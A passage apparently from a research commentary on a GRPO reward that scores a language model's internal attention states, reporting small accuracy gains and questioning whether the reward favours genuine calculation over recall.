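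Adding this reward to GRPO raised average accuracy from 33.4% to 34.8% for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 45.5% to 45.7% for a 4-billion-parameter model. The chance of at least one right answer in eight attempts rose more, from 52.6% to 56.0% for the smaller model and from 61.7% to 65.1% for the larger. Among responses with right answers, the scores correlated at 0.36 to 0.40 with another language model's ratings of the reasoning, so the scoring network had learned something besides which answers were right.

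This reward can give different scores to two policies that write identical text if their internal states differ, but the method doesn't ensure that the better policy scores higher. The scoring network learns from whether answers are correct, so it favours whatever internal patterns accompany correct answers in its training data. If the model usually got easy questions right by recalling the answers, the pattern for recall might score higher than the one for calculation.

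The scrambled attention weights don't solve this problem. Han and colleagues scramble only the weights they give to the scoring network and don't rerun the language model to see how its answer would change. The scoring network therefore learns to recognise natural attention patterns rather than to identify the patterns that cause the answer. To test whether the reward favours the computing policy, one could train two copies of a model, one with the reward and one without. One could then change the totals in their written working and compare how often their answers follow the change.
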